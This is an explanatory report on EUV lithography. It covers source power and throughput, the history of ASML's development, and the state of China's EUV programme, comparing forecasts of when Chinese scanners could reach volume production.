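Four mirrors shape the light into a narrow strip and direct it onto the mask. The mask is also a multilayer mirror, with the circuit pattern on top in a material that absorbs EUV. Six more mirrors shrink the image fourfold and project it onto the wafer. The mask and the wafer move in step, so the strip sweeps across the whole pattern. One sweep takes about 5,000 pulses, or a tenth of a second, according to *EUV-induced Hydrogen Plasma* (Van de Kerkhof, Yakunin and colleagues, 2021). The light then stops for a few milliseconds while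 the wafer stage moves to the next field.

The stage has to make these moves with nanometre accuracy inside the vacuum chamber, where many ordinary materials would release gases that contaminate the mirrors. The chamber also holds hydrogen at about one twenty-thousandth of atmospheric pressure. EUV light turns some of it into a plasma that keeps the mirrors clean but attacks other parts of the machine.

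The table follows the power through a scanner with a 250 W source, the level at which chipmakers began volume production.

| Point in the machine | Power |
|---|---|
| Electricity for the laser | about 1,000,000 W |
| Laser light | more than 20,000 W |
| EUV light from the plasma | about 1,000 W |
| EUV light entering the scanner | 250 W |
| EUV light at the mask | 50 W |
| EUV light at the wafer | about 1.5 W |

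Only one or two millionths of the electricity reaches the wafer as useful light. Within the scanner, the mirrors cause most of the loss. Shintake (2024), in *Can we improve the energy efficiency of EUV lithography?*, calculates that ten mirrors, each reflecting 65% of the light, pass on 1.3% of it (0.65 to the tenth power).

### Source power, dose and wafers per hour

The wafer figure in the table comes from the relation between power and throughput:

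wafers per hour = 3,600 / (overhead + dose × exposed area / power at the wafer)

The overhead is the time the scanner spends on each wafer without exposing it, mostly moving between fields and swapping wafers. ASML's *TWINSCAN NXE:3400C* gives a throughput of 170 wafers per hour at a dose of 20 millijoules per square centimetre (mJ/cm²) and 135 at 30, or 21.2 and 26.7 seconds per wafer. The overhead is the same at both doses, so the scanner spends the extra 5.5 seconds delivering the extra 10 mJ/cm². ASML's *TWINSCAN NXE:3400B* bases the throughput of that machine's predecessor on 96 fields of 26 by 33 mm, a total of 824 square centimetres. Over that area the extra dose is 8.2 joules, and delivering it in 5.5 seconds takes 1.5 W. At the lower dose, exposure therefore takes 11 seconds and overhead the other 10.

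With these values, the formula gives the effect of a different dose or source, assuming that power at the wafer rises and falls with source power.

| Source power | Dose | Exposure time | Wafers per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 W | 20 mJ/cm² | 275 s | 13 |
| 250 W | 20 mJ/cm² | 11 s | 170 |
| 250 W | 30 mJ/cm² | 16 s | 135 |
| 250 W | 45 mJ/cm² | 25 s | 103 |
| 500 W | 30 mJ/cm² | 8 s | 195 |

With a weak source, throughput rises almost in proportion to power. But doubling the power of a 250 W source raises throughput by only 44%, because the overhead time stays the same. A newcomer with a strong source would therefore still need a very fast stage.

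Chipmakers cannot simply lower the dose to save time. An EUV photon carries 14 times as much energy as a 193 nm photon, so the same dose contains one-fourteenth as many photons. At 20 mJ/cm², about 14 photons land on each square nanometre, and fewer react with the resist. Random variation in their number can break a line or close a hole. *Enhanced Extreme Ultraviolet Emission from Laser-heated Blow-Off Tin Plasmas* (2026) predicts that finer features will therefore need higher doses, which require stronger sources.

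ASML is still improving its EUV sources. *ASML hits 1,000 W in EUV source proof of concept* (Van Gerven, 2026) reports that the best industrial source now delivers 600 W and that the 1,000 W version fires its laser at 100,000 droplets a second. ASML expects the new source to raise throughput from 220 to about 330 wafers per hour by 2030, according to *ASML unveils EUV light source upgrade to boost chip output* (Evertiq, 2026). A second supplier that reached 250 W would match the source power of ASML's 2018 machines.

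A newcomer could use a weaker source if its scanner had fewer mirrors. Shintake proposes two mirrors in the projector and two in front of the mask. Together they would pass 18% of the light, so 20 W entering the scanner would be enough for 100 wafers per hour. But the design has an NA of only 0.2, which limits it to a half-pitch of 24 nm, compared with 13 nm for ASML's ordinary EUV scanners. The mirrors also need central holes that cut out part of the image. *A Two-Mirror Faceted Projection System for EUV Lithography* (2026) proposes flat facets that would print much finer features. Both proposals rest on simulations, and neither addresses how to manufacture the mirrors.

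### From the first images to a prototype

Hiroo Kinoshita, a researcher at the Japanese telephone company NTT, began to consider the idea in 1984. He had found no lens or mirror that could focus such short wavelengths until he read about the new multilayer mirrors, according to SPIE's *Hiroo Kinoshita*. In 1986 he showed his first images to the Japan Society of Applied Physics, whose members doubted them.

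American researchers fared no better at first. *Tracing the Emergence of Extreme Ultraviolet Lithography* (VerWey, 2024) recounts that when Bell Laboratories proposed the idea to the US government in 1986, reviewers replied that silicon chips would never need features as small as 100 nm. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory designed a complete system in 1988, and by the early 1990s Bell and Sandia National Laboratories had demonstrated one with a laser-plasma source.

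The US Department of Energy stopped funding its EUV programme in the mid-1990s. Intel paid to keep the researchers together, and in 1997 it led other chipmakers in founding a consortium, EUV LLC. The consortium hired three national laboratories, with more than 100 researchers, and aimed to have a machine ready for factories in 2004. The plan was risky, since an industry task force had just ranked EUV fourth among possible successors to DUV, behind methods that used X-rays, electrons and ions. ASML joined in 1999. The consortium built a working prototype but closed in 2004 with no production machine close to ready.

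By then the need seemed less urgent, because chipmakers had found ways to get finer features from DUV. The remaining EUV problems were also hard. VerWey lists the power and lifetime of the source, mask defects, protecting masks during use, the lifetime and quality of the mirrors, and the resist. At a 2005 conference, a keynote speaker predicted that nobody would ever print a wafer for profit with EUV.

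ASML assigned a small team to build its own prototype in 2001. In 2006 it shipped two demonstration tools, one to imec and one to a research centre in Albany, New York, where researchers made the first full-field test chips in 2008. The first pre-production machine, the NXE:3100, went to Samsung in 2010, and the first production model, the NXE:3300, followed in 2013. Samsung phones with EUV-made chips went on sale in 2019, and TSMC began 5 nm production with EUV in 2020. According to *Making EUV* (Hofman, 2022), Jos Benschop, who started ASML's EUV programme in 1997, had once predicted that EUV would be in volume production in 2006.

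### A decade short of light

*ASML’s road to 1000-watt EUV source power* (van Gerven, 2025) gives low source power as by far the main reason for the delay after 2010. The table shows how slowly power rose.

| Year | Source power | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| 2006 | 10 W | Design value for ASML's demonstration tools |
| 2009 | 75 W | Cymer's test result, with 100 W promised within the quarter |
| 2011–2012 | 7–11 W | NXE:3100 machines at chipmakers |
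| 2013 | 50 W | Development systems |
| 2014 | over 40 W | First NXE:3300 machines |
| 2015 | 40–80 W | About a week of stable running at TSMC and Intel |
| Early 2016 | 210 W | One hour on a research system |
| 2017 | 250 W | ASML announces that it has reached its target |
| 2018 | about 250 W | Samsung and TSMC find the output satisfactory |

The 2009 figure comes from Laser Focus World's *Cymer and ASML ship first EUV source that could extend Moore's law* (2009). Two years later, customers' machines had about a seventh of that power and exposed at most 7 wafers an hour, according to the same magazine's *EUV lithography has yet to find its way into the fab*. A short test at high power is weak evidence that a source will work in a factory, where every field must receive the right dose. Fomenkov and colleagues count only power that stays within the dose tolerance for at least an hour, and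 rival sources should be measured the same way.

EUV sources in 2011 used a simple laser in which the tin droplet acted as one of the mirrors. The droplet triggered its own pulse, so timing was easy, but engineers could not control the pulse's shape. The laser delivered about 8 kW to the droplets, the plasma converted only 0.8% of that into EUV light, and the system kept 45% of its output in reserve to correct the dose.

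Cymer then switched to a separate oscillator that sends a small, well-shaped pulse through a chain of amplifiers. This raised the power to 30 W but barely improved the conversion. Adding the pre-pulse raised conversion to about 2.5%, because a spread-out droplet absorbs the main pulse more evenly. Better pulses and a less dense target brought it above 5% by 2016. The laser was then about two and a half times as powerful as in 2011 and the conversion six times as efficient, which together explain a 16-fold gain. A smaller reserve would account for much of the rest.

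ASML and its partners also tried approaches they later dropped. ASML considered xenon as the fuel before it turned to tin, which converts laser energy into 13.5 nm light more efficiently. Researchers tested solid tin surfaces, tapes, sprays and thin jets, but these produced more debris than droplets. Discharge sources, which make plasma with an electric current rather than a powerful laser, ran in the demonstration tools and in one of the six NXE:3100s that Mizoguchi counts. The Japanese company Ushio reached a few tens of watts with a discharge source, then redirected the technology to mask inspection, which needs less power.

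### Mirrors, masks, resist and uptime

Engineers had expected the mirrors to be the hardest part before the source became their main worry. Zeiss and its research partners made early progress on the coatings around 2000, and Hofman reports that optics soon dropped off the list of critical issues. But the collector mirror, which sits closest to the plasma, kept wearing out. Mizoguchi reports that it lost 0.6% of its reflectivity per billion pulses in 2015, 0.4% in 2017 and 0.1% in 2020. At 50,000 pulses a second, a 2015 collector would have lost a tenth of its reflectivity in about four days of firing, and a 2020 collector in 23 days.

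Masks posed a different problem, because a speck buried under the mask's multilayer can distort the pattern in every field, and removing it would damage the films above. Chipmakers therefore needed nearly flawless blanks and machines that could inspect them. After EUV LLC closed, the American research consortium SEMATECH built facilities to help develop both mask blanks and resist. The resist had to combine fine resolution, smooth lines and a low dose, and improving one usually makes another worse.

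Replacing worn parts stopped the scanner for long periods. Changing a collector once took 50 hours, and later about 7. Photonics Media's *EUV Exposure Tool* (2016) reports that five customers' machines averaged more than 80% availability over four weeks in 2016. By 2018 availability was around 90%, still lower than chipmakers were used to.

Output continued to improve for years after the first commercial chips. ASML (2023) reported that no EUV machine exposed more than 500,000 wafers in 2019, one did in 2020, 15 did in 2021 and 51 did in 2022. Since 127 of the latest machines were in use at the end of 2021, most were still below that mark in 2022. Patel's assumption of 590,000 passes per scanner each year therefore looks reasonable for the fleet of that time, though low for the best machines. The best weekly average in 2022 was more than 2,900 wafers a day, about three quarters of that model's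 rated speed.

### Who paid

No single figure covers the cost of developing EUV. ASML's *EUV lithography systems* puts the company's own research spending at more than €6 billion over 17 years. Before that, Intel approved $200 million for EUV in 1992, and EUV LLC committed $250 million to the national laboratories in 1997. The Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, spent about $1 billion on advanced lithography between 1991 and 2005, though not all of it on EUV. Suppliers, chipmakers and the Japanese and European governments spent additional money.

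By 2012 ASML was short of cash, and its customers' EUV machines could expose only a few wafers an hour. It asked its largest customers to invest. Intel promised €829 million for research, and TSMC and Samsung promised €276 million each, for a total of €1.38 billion over five years. The three also agreed to buy 23% of ASML for €3.85 billion. ASML (2012) stated that it would return all the money from the shares to its other shareholders, and Intel (2012) explained that part of the research money was for a planned move to larger wafers. VerWey nevertheless describes the combined sum as funding for EUV.

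The customers' promises brought ASML money and tied the three leading chipmakers to the success of its machine. ASML then offered $2.5 billion for Cymer, which was struggling with the cost of developing the light source, and completed the purchase in 2013.

### Why Nikon and Canon dropped out

Canon and Nikon led the world in lithography sales in the mid-1990s, and both put much of their early effort into successors to DUV other than EUV. Canon worked on X-ray lithography until 2001 and Nikon on electron projection until 2005. The US government also kept the EUV LLC consortium from licensing its technology to Japanese toolmakers. The consortium's former head later said this restriction had prevented strong competition in EUV.

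Both companies still built EUV machines. Canon made a small-field tool, and in 2007 Nikon reported that it would ship two full machines, one to Intel and one to a Japanese research venture. Canon gave up on EUV in 2009 and Nikon in 2011. By then ASML's pre-production tool cost $120 million, compared with the $15 to $20 million quoted in 2001. Mizoguchi adds that Japan's public funding for EUV scanners ended in March 2011. ASML had taken much of the DUV market, so the Japanese companies could not justify paying for EUV themselves.

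Their exit also ended the development of a promising light source. A team at the Japanese machinery maker Komatsu was the first to combine tin droplets, a pre-pulse and a carbon dioxide laser, the method ASML uses today. Komatsu's subsidiary Gigaphoton later demonstrated 330 W, enough for volume production by the standards of 2018. But ASML owned a rival supplier and nobody else was building EUV scanners, so Gigaphoton had no customer and closed the development site in 2022.

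### What a follower could skip and what it would have to repeat

Engineers starting an EUV programme today would know that EUV works, that chipmakers will pay for it and which wavelength to use. They could skip xenon, the early droplet-triggered laser and the years when the industry was divided between EUV, X-rays and electron beams. Published papers describe the size and speed of the droplets, the order of the laser pulses and the use of hydrogen. Secure funding would also prevent interruptions like those of the 1990s.

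This knowledge would save less time on the machine itself. By 2013 ASML and Cymer had settled on tin droplets with a pre-pulse and an amplified laser, and had reached 50 W. They needed four more years to reach 250 W, and customers began selling products made with the machines two years after that. The companies spent most of those six years raising power, controlling the dose, protecting the collector and keeping the machine running. A follower would have to do each of these things too.

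A rival would also need suppliers, since ASML makes only about 15% of an EUV machine itself, according to VerWey. The AI Futures Project notes that Zeiss supplies the optics through a subsidiary that works only with ASML, which owns 24.9% of it. The rival would therefore have to learn to polish and coat mirrors to the same standard, a skill Zeiss built over decades.

Chipmakers would also have to relearn part of the process. Benschop says that after the first EUV machines arrived, chipmakers needed one or two generations of chips to adapt their masks, resists and design software. Customers of a new scanner maker could reuse some of that work, especially if they already had ASML's machines. They would still have to qualify the process again, as with Nikon's immersion scanners, and find out which faults came from the new scanner.

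Some of this work takes a fixed amount of time, however much money is available. At 50,000 pulses a second, testing whether a collector survives 100 billion pulses, the lifetime Fomenkov and colleagues reported in 2017, takes 23 days of continuous firing. The industry's original target was 30,000 hours, more than 50 times as long.

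## China's EUV programme and when it could produce chips

China has a prototype EUV scanner that produces light, but nobody has reported a working chip made with it. *How China built its 'Manhattan Project' to rival the West* (Potkin, Reuters, December 2025) reports that a team in a high-security laboratory in Shenzhen finished the machine in early 2025. The government wants working chips from it by 2028, while people close to the project consider 2030 more realistic. Volume production would take years longer, and most outside forecasts put it in the late 2030s or beyond.

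### The Shenzhen prototype

Former ASML engineers built the prototype by reverse-engineering the company's EUV scanners. They include recently retired Chinese-born engineers, and some work under false names to keep the project secret. Reuters' sources said the job would have been nearly impossible without the engineers' knowledge. Since 2019 China has offered chip experts working abroad signing bonuses that start at 3 to 5 million yuan ($420,000 to $700,000). The government runs the project, and Huawei coordinates the companies and research institutes involved, which have thousands of engineers working on it.

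The team takes parts from older ASML machines and buys other parts second-hand, sometimes through intermediaries who hide the final buyer. It also uses export-restricted components from Nikon and Canon. About 100 recent graduates dismantle and reassemble parts of DUV and EUV machines. A camera films each desk, and anyone who successfully reassembles a component earns a bonus.

The resulting prototype is crude and fills nearly a whole factory floor, while ASML's most advanced EUV scanners are about the size of a school bus. After failing to match ASML's compact design, the engineers made the machine many times larger to get more power. It lags behind ASML's scanners mainly because the engineers have struggled to obtain mirrors as good as those from Zeiss.

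These details come from a few anonymous sources, and the Chinese authorities did not comment. Later reports support the outline but add little detail. RANE's *China mass production of immersion DUV lithography machines begins* (2026) cites a July report by The Information that Chinese toolmakers were developing EUV prototypes. WinFuture's *Huawei bestätigt die Entwicklung chinesischer EUV-Lithografie* (2026) reports that Richard Yu, who heads Huawei's consumer business, confirmed in October that China was working on its own EUV tools but gave no timetable. Tom's Hardware reported that the Shenzhen machine had still not exposed a wafer as of August 2026.

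Earlier rumours were much more optimistic. In March 2025 Chinese media claimed that Huawei would begin trial production with a domestic EUV scanner that year and mass production in 2026, but nobody has confirmed either claim.

### Four ways to make the light

Low source power delayed ASML's EUV scanners more than any other problem, and Chinese groups are working on at least four kinds of source.

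Lin Nan, once ASML's head of light source technology, leads a team at the Shanghai Institute of Optics and Fine Mechanics. Like ASML, the team makes plasma by firing a laser at tin, but it uses a solid-state laser instead of a carbon dioxide laser. This would avoid having to copy the drive laser of more than 17 tonnes that the German company Trumpf builds for ASML. zhangxinyue (2025) reported that Lin's team has converted 3.42% of the laser's energy into EUV light. A commercial source would need about 5.5%, according to Tom's Hardware.

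An EUV source's power depends on both its laser power and its conversion efficiency. ASML's 250 W source of 2018 needed about 1,000 W of EUV light at the plasma, which took just over 20 kW of laser power. At 3.42% conversion, producing the same amount of light at the plasma would take about 29 kW.

Zhao Yongpeng's group at the Harbin Institute of Technology is working on an EUV source in which a laser vaporises tin between two electrodes and a high-voltage current then turns the vapour into plasma. Supporters expect such a source to be smaller, simpler and cheaper than ASML's, according to TrendForce. In older discharge sources, heat and corrosion quickly wore out the electrodes. Using a laser for some of the heating reduces this wear, but TrendForce reports that the method is still less reliable than ASML's.

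The Harbin group's source has reached about 100 W, according to Tom's Hardware, compared with 600 W for ASML's best production source. That would be well above the few tens of watts that Ushio achieved in Japan before it gave up on discharge sources for scanners. But Tom's Hardware does not report where in the system the group measured the power or how long the source ran.

In October 2026 the start-up Langdao Silex showed a complete laser-plasma EUV source at a trade fair in Shanghai. The company was founded in 2024 and has roots at Tsinghua University, according to Tom's Hardware's *China startup demoes prototype EUV light source*. Its product page lists a 1,000 W laser, more than 15 W of EUV light and over 100 hours of continuous running, according to EconoTimes' *Langdao Displays EUV Light-Source Prototype in Shanghai*. HardverFokusz.hu's *Kínai EUV fényforrás prototípust mutattak be*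 (2026) also reports a conversion efficiency of more than 2%.

Langdao probably measured its 15 W before most of the losses between the plasma and the scanner, though it has not said where. Its other figures, a 1,000 W laser and 2% conversion, imply about 20 W of EUV light at the plasma. ASML's 2018 source delivered only about a quarter of its plasma's light to the scanner, and at that ratio Langdao's source would deliver about 5 W.

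The main advance is the greater use of Chinese parts. The Shenzhen prototype made EUV light earlier, but with salvaged components, while Langdao's staff said 90% of their source was Chinese. 钛媒体's *厚度决定速度* reports that the company worked on the tin droplets, laser and software itself and could obtain the collector mirror and vacuum equipment from Chinese suppliers. Staff at the fair said mass production was three to five years away, but this estimate is for the source, not a scanner. Ahn Jin-ho, an EUV researcher at Hanyang University in Seoul, told Jo (2026), in *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide*, that a Korean maker of sources for inspection equipment could announce a similar success, and that it would mean little for chip production.

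The fourth approach, steady-state microbunching, uses a particle accelerator instead of tin. A group at Tsinghua University is developing it. Electrons circulate in a ring and emit light as magnets bend their path. Electrons normally radiate out of step, so the power rises in proportion to their number. If they travel in clumps shorter than the wavelength of the light, they radiate in step, and the power rises with the square of their number. The difficulty is keeping clumps only a few nanometres long from spreading out over many laps.

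A ring of this kind would avoid the debris that wears out collector mirrors, but it would be 100 to 150 metres around, so a chipmaker would have to plan the factory around it. The scanner would also still need the same mirrors, stages and masks as any other EUV scanner. The Tsinghua group has reportedly received funding for a test site in Xiongan, a new city near Beijing, though Tom's Hardware still classes the scheme as an academic project.

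### Mirrors, stages, masks and resist

The Changchun Institute of Optics, Fine Mechanics and Physics, part of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, worked out how to feed EUV light into the prototype's optics, which allowed the machine to start operating in 2025. Reuters' sources said the optics still needed much refinement. heise online's *China is said to have a functioning EUV lithography system* illustrates the standard they must meet: if a Zeiss mirror were as big as the Earth, its largest bump would be the size of a toy car.

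Small shortfalls in the mirrors' reflectivity compound along the light's path. If each of ten mirrors reflected 60% of the light instead of 65%, less than half as much would reach the wafer, and the source would have to be more than twice as powerful to compensate. Errors in the mirrors' shape are worse, because they blur or distort the image, and a stronger source can't correct that.

China's lens makers also seem to lag in DUV, which is easier than EUV. *China's answer to ASML runs on German lenses* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites a Financial Times report that the country's leading immersion scanner uses projection lenses from Zeiss. Zeiss says it sells lithography optics only to ASML.

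China's claimed progress on the stages that carry the wafers comes without measurements of their speed or accuracy. In early 2026 senior figures from SMIC, the flash maker YMTC and the toolmaker Naura wrote that China had made "breakthroughs" in the EUV laser, the optics and a dual-stage platform, which measures one wafer while the scanner exposes another. They added that China still had to combine these parts and should solve that problem by 2030, according to an article reposted on SemiWiki.

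China would also need EUV masks, which require nearly flawless blanks and inspection machines. Reuters' account of the project does not mention masks. The AI Futures Project judges that Chinese companies have barely begun research on EUV resist, and a Chinese scanner that depended on Japanese resist would remain exposed to export controls.

| Part | Best Chinese result reported | ASML and its suppliers |
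|---|---|---|
| Solid-state laser plasma | 3.42% conversion | about 5.5%, with a carbon dioxide laser |
| Discharge plasma | about 100 W | not used in current scanners |
| Complete laser-plasma source | over 15 W, for over 100 hours | 600 W in production, 1,000 W demonstrated |
| Accelerator source | test site planned | not used |
| Mirrors | enough to run the prototype, but far from Zeiss's standard | in volume production |
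| Stages | "breakthrough" without figures | overlay of 0.9 nm on the NXE:3800E |
| Masks | none reported for the prototype | in volume production |
| Resist | research barely begun | in volume production, largely in Japan |

TrendForce (2025) estimates that the light source, optics, masks and vacuum environment each took about ten years of research to come close to volume production. China can develop them in parallel, as ASML and its partners did, but the slowest will determine when the scanner is ready.

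### What a weak source would mean for output

The throughput formula for ASML's scanners gives a rough idea of how many wafers these sources could process. The table assumes a dose of 30 millijoules per square centimetre, ASML's mirrors and stages, 20 EUV exposures per wafer and 90% uptime. The first row uses the estimate of the power Langdao's source would deliver to a scanner, and the second uses its 15 W figure without adjustment.

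| Power entering the scanner | Wafers per hour | Finished wafers per month from one scanner |
|---|---|---|
| 5 W | 4 | 140 |
| 15 W | 13 | 420 |
| 100 W | 70 | 2,300 |
| 250 W | 135 | 4,400 |
| 600 W | 211 | 6,900 |

A source like Langdao's would be useful only for research. But if Harbin's 100 W reached the scanner and held steady, nine scanners could print the EUV layers of 20,000 wafers a month, roughly China's advanced output today. A government that wants chips regardless of cost could therefore start production with a source that ASML's customers would reject.

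The other parts of the machine would probably lower these figures. If its mirrors reflected 60% of the light and it ran 45% of the time, a 100 W scanner would finish about 580 wafers a month. China would then need around 35 scanners, which is still a feasible number to build. But this calculation leaves out yield, and poor mirrors or unsteady exposure could ruin most of the chips at any throughput.

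To compete on cost, China would also have to keep up with ASML's improvements. Tom's Hardware's *ASML makes breakthrough in EUV chipmaking tech* reports that ASML's lead technologist for the EUV light source sees a reasonably clear path to 1,500 W.

### A forecast based on ASML's history

In June 2026, the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, and the publication The Substrate estimated when Chinese-made scanners would be in large-scale commercial use. They gave separate estimates for immersion scanners that can make 7 nm chips and EUV scanners that can make 5 nm chips. Test machines and sample chips do not count.

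They used two methods. The industry-level method takes the time from the world's first work on a technology to its commercial use, and adds it to the year China began. The product-level method matches China's best current machine to an old ASML machine, and adds the time ASML then took to reach commercial use. They calculated an early and a late date with each method.

| Milestone and method | Precedent | Gap | Chinese starting point | Result |
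|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immersion, industry | First DUV research tool (1988) to TSMC's 7 nm production (2018) | 30 years | SMEE's founding (2002) | 2032 |
| Immersion, industry | ASML's first 248 nm scanner (1991) to TSMC's 7 nm production (2018) | 27 years | SMEE's first 248 nm scanner (2011) | 2038 |
| Immersion, product | ASML's machines of 2007 to its first 7 nm-capable scanner (2015) | 8 years | Yuliangsheng's prototype (2025) | 2033 |
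| Immersion, product | ASML's machines of 2007 to TSMC's 7 nm production (2018) | 11 years | Yuliangsheng's prototype (2025) | 2036 |
| EUV, industry | EUV LLC (1997) to TSMC's 5 nm production (2020) | 23 years | Made in China 2025 plan (2015) | 2038 |
| EUV, industry | EUV LLC (1997) to TSMC's 5 nm production (2020) | 23 years | Huawei's move into chipmaking tools (2021) | 2044 |
| EUV, product | ASML's demonstration tools in 2008 to TSMC's 5 nm production (2020) | 12 years | Shenzhen prototype (2025) | 2037 |
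| EUV, product | ASML's demonstration tools in 2006 to TSMC's 5 nm production (2020) | 14 years | Shenzhen prototype (2025) | 2039 |

The ranges are therefore 2032 to 2038 for immersion and 2037 to 2044 for EUV. The forecasters treat each method's midpoint as its median, which gives about 2035 for immersion by either method, and 2038 or 2041 for EUV, depending on the method. They present these dates as a starting point to adjust in light of other evidence, and think any forecast that puts either milestone in the 2020s needs strong justification.

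The industry-level dates depend heavily on the chosen starting year. For EUV, counting from the founding of EUV LLC in 1997 gives a gap of 23 years and an early date of 2015 + 23 = 2038. Counting from 1986, when Kinoshita showed his first EUV images, gives a gap of 34 years and a date of 2049. Counting from 2001, when ASML assigned a team to build its own prototype, gives 19 years and 2034. The right starting year is the one in which the rest of the world had got as far as China had by 2015, and choosing it is a matter of judgement.

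The product-level method avoids this problem, but it depends on comparing the Shenzhen machine with the right ASML machine. Researchers made full-field test chips with an ASML demonstration tool in 2008, whereas the Shenzhen machine had not exposed a wafer by August 2026. If the Shenzhen machine is closer to ASML's first prototype, which heise online dates to 2001, the gap grows to 19 years and the estimate becomes 2044.

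### How other forecasts compare

Other forecasts look further apart than they are, because they concern different milestones.

| Forecaster | Milestone | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese government, according to Reuters | Working chips from the prototype | 2028 |
| People close to the project | Working chips from the prototype | 2030 |
| Dylan Patel, March 2026 | Fully Chinese DUV tools and pre-commercial EUV tools | by 2030 |
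| UBS, September 2026 | Volume production with immersion scanners | 2028 to 2031 |
| UBS, September 2026 | A real alternative to ASML's EUV scanners | unlikely before 2036 |
| Ahn Jin-ho, April 2026 | EUV scanners for high-volume production | unlikely before 2036 |
| Head of Zeiss's semiconductor business, September 2026 | A Chinese EUV scanner | about 2041 |
| AI Futures Project, June 2026 | 7 nm immersion scanners in large-scale use | 2032 to 2038 |
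| AI Futures Project, June 2026 | 5 nm EUV scanners in large-scale use | 2037 to 2044 |

The insiders' date of 2030 and a forecast of around 2040 could both be right. TSMC began 5 nm production with EUV 12 years after researchers made test chips with ASML's demonstration tool. If China made its first working EUV chips in 2028 or 2030 and then needed as long as ASML and TSMC did, volume production would follow in 2040 or 2042. Patel's forecast of pre-commercial EUV tools by 2030 is consistent with this timeline, since ASML had such tools for more than a decade before anyone sold chips made with them. In The Star's *China’s EUV goals not likely this decade* (2026), Ahn also accepts that China could demonstrate a single EUV system.

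The bank UBS based its estimate on patents, especially for light sources and lasers. It concluded that China was about where ASML had been in 2004, some 15 years before EUV systems were mass-produced, according to TrendForce's *China’s DUV Could Reach High-Volume Production in 2–5 Years* (2026). At the same pace, counting from 2026, China would reach mass production in about 2041. Patent counts are a weak measure of maturity, because they show where engineers are working but not how well their machines run. The estimate is also not fully independent of the AI Futures Project's, since both use ASML's history as their yardstick.

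The head of Zeiss's semiconductor business said it was reasonable to assume China would need another 15 years, but added that outsiders could hardly judge its progress, according to 快科技's *对华禁售EUV光刻机 美欧成最大输家！* (2026). In the same article, a veteran of China's chip supply chain dismissed such estimates as meaningless and warned against underestimating Chinese engineers. Zeiss is well placed to judge how hard the mirrors are to make, but it also profits from ASML's monopoly.

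RAND's *How to Forecast China's Lithography Leap* compared two ways of forecasting what China could produce by 2026 and by 2030. The American research organisation used crowdsourced forecasts and the Delphi method, in which a panel of experts gives estimates, discusses them and revises them. The two groups named similar influences, but the experts were slightly more accurate and put more weight on how little time China had, according to ThinkTankWeekly's *How to Forecast China's Lithography Leap* (2026). Accuracy can so far be judged only on the 2026 questions, and scepticism was the safe choice over such a short period, so the result is little help in choosing between 2035 and 2042.

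### Could China be faster or slower than ASML?

The AI Futures Project's ranges are based only on ASML's history. They reflect different choices of dates within that history, not the full uncertainty about China's future. Three companies tried to sell EUV scanners, and only ASML succeeded. Nikon and Canon built EUV machines but gave up. A forecast based on ASML alone is therefore a rough estimate of when China might succeed, assuming it does.

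According to 钛媒体, Chinese companies needed about 20 years to develop etching machines for advanced memory chips, and at least 15 to become serious competitors in film deposition. If China's EUV programme took as long, counting from 2015, it would finish between 2030 and 2035. Those dates are probably the earliest to expect, because an EUV scanner is much harder to build than etching or deposition tools.

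Followers can copy what worked, but China has already used part of this advantage to build its prototype. The product-level method starts from that prototype, so it already includes the time saved. China still has to do most of the work that took ASML longest.

Chinese hackers have broken into ASML several times, according to the AI Futures Project, and a former ASML employee took trade secrets to China. Stolen designs could still save years, especially for software and calibration. But the prototype already draws on the knowledge of former ASML engineers. It also contains salvaged parts, which make China's industry look more advanced than it is and which Chinese suppliers must eventually replace with their own. The AI Futures Project allowed for this by comparing the prototype with ASML's demonstration tools rather than the more complete NXE:3100 of 2010.

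State funding spares China's EUV programme the shortage of money that nearly stopped ASML. ASML's suppliers would not invest without a business case, and by 2012 ASML itself was short of cash. The third phase of China's national chip fund has $47.5 billion, and lithography is one of its main targets. Chinese chipmakers could also want more than 100 EUV scanners a year. This funding and potential demand should keep the programme going through a long period without sales.

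*Breakthroughs or Boasts?*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that China's way of funding research leads to duplicated projects and keeps unworkable ones alive. Local governments, universities and companies exaggerate their progress to win recognition and more funding. The industry leaders who claimed breakthroughs in EUV parts also called China's tool industry "small, fragmented, and weak" and asked for consolidation. Kim Hyung-joon of Seoul National University, quoted by Jo, thinks that publicity about prototypes helps state-backed projects attract money. Pursuing four competing light sources reduces the risk that one failure stops the programme, but it also divides the programme's best engineers.

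The strongest reason to expect delay is that China's programme has weaker suppliers and customers than ASML had. Zeiss and Trumpf already led the world in optics and lasers before they worked on EUV, while many of their Chinese counterparts grew out of university research. ASML also had TSMC, Samsung and Intel to test its machines. SMIC has less experience at the leading edge and lower yields, so its engineers will find it harder to tell whether the scanner or another step caused a bad wafer. Export controls on etching, deposition and measuring tools could make this testing harder still.

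AI could speed up China's work in ways that weren't available to ASML. EUV scanners run on millions of lines of code, which coding agents can already help to write. Better simulations could replace some experiments, and automated laboratories could run the rest faster. The AI Futures Project leaves AI out of its base rates and considers its effect a major uncertainty. To reach volume production by 2030, China would have to work at least 2.4 times as fast, doing in five years what took 12 to 14 the first time. Faster design alone is unlikely to achieve that, because engineers must still polish mirrors, run sources for thousands of hours and process real wafers.

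Some of these influences would bring production forward and others would delay it, but nobody has measured any of them well enough to justify moving the forecast far. The late 2030s remain the best estimate for large-scale production. China could make a small number of chips earlier, at high cost, because it cannot buy a better EUV scanner and may accept a poor one. In 2015, seven to nine years after the demonstration tools, TSMC and Intel had machines that ran for about a week at 40 to 80 W. The same interval after the Shenzhen prototype would end between 2032 and 2034.

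### Does the July 2026 immersion news change the forecast?

A month after the forecast appeared, the press reported that Aishengna had begun to make immersion scanners and planned about 20 for 2027. This is consistent with the forecast of 2032 at the earliest, which concerns large-scale production of 7 nm chips. Aishengna's first machines print 28 nm-class features and are for validation. Some headlines called the scanner work mass production, but Li (2026), in *China's first home-grown immersion DUV production reveals real test beyond prototypes*, describes it as a move towards limited commercial deployment.

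The forecasters had also taken into account that SMIC was testing Yuliangsheng's prototype and that its makers hoped for mass production as early as 2027. They expected a machine of that date to resemble ASML's NXT:1950i, which they date to 2009. ASML brought out its first 7 nm-capable immersion scanner six years after that model, and TSMC began 7 nm production nine years after it. Adding those intervals to 2027 gives 2033 and 2036, the product-level range in the original forecast, so deliveries on schedule would be consistent with it.

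UBS's shorter estimate of two to five years also fits this if it refers to volume production of any kind. A factory could use Chinese scanners to mass-produce 28 nm chips, or for the coarser layers of 7 nm chips, years before it used them for the finest layers.

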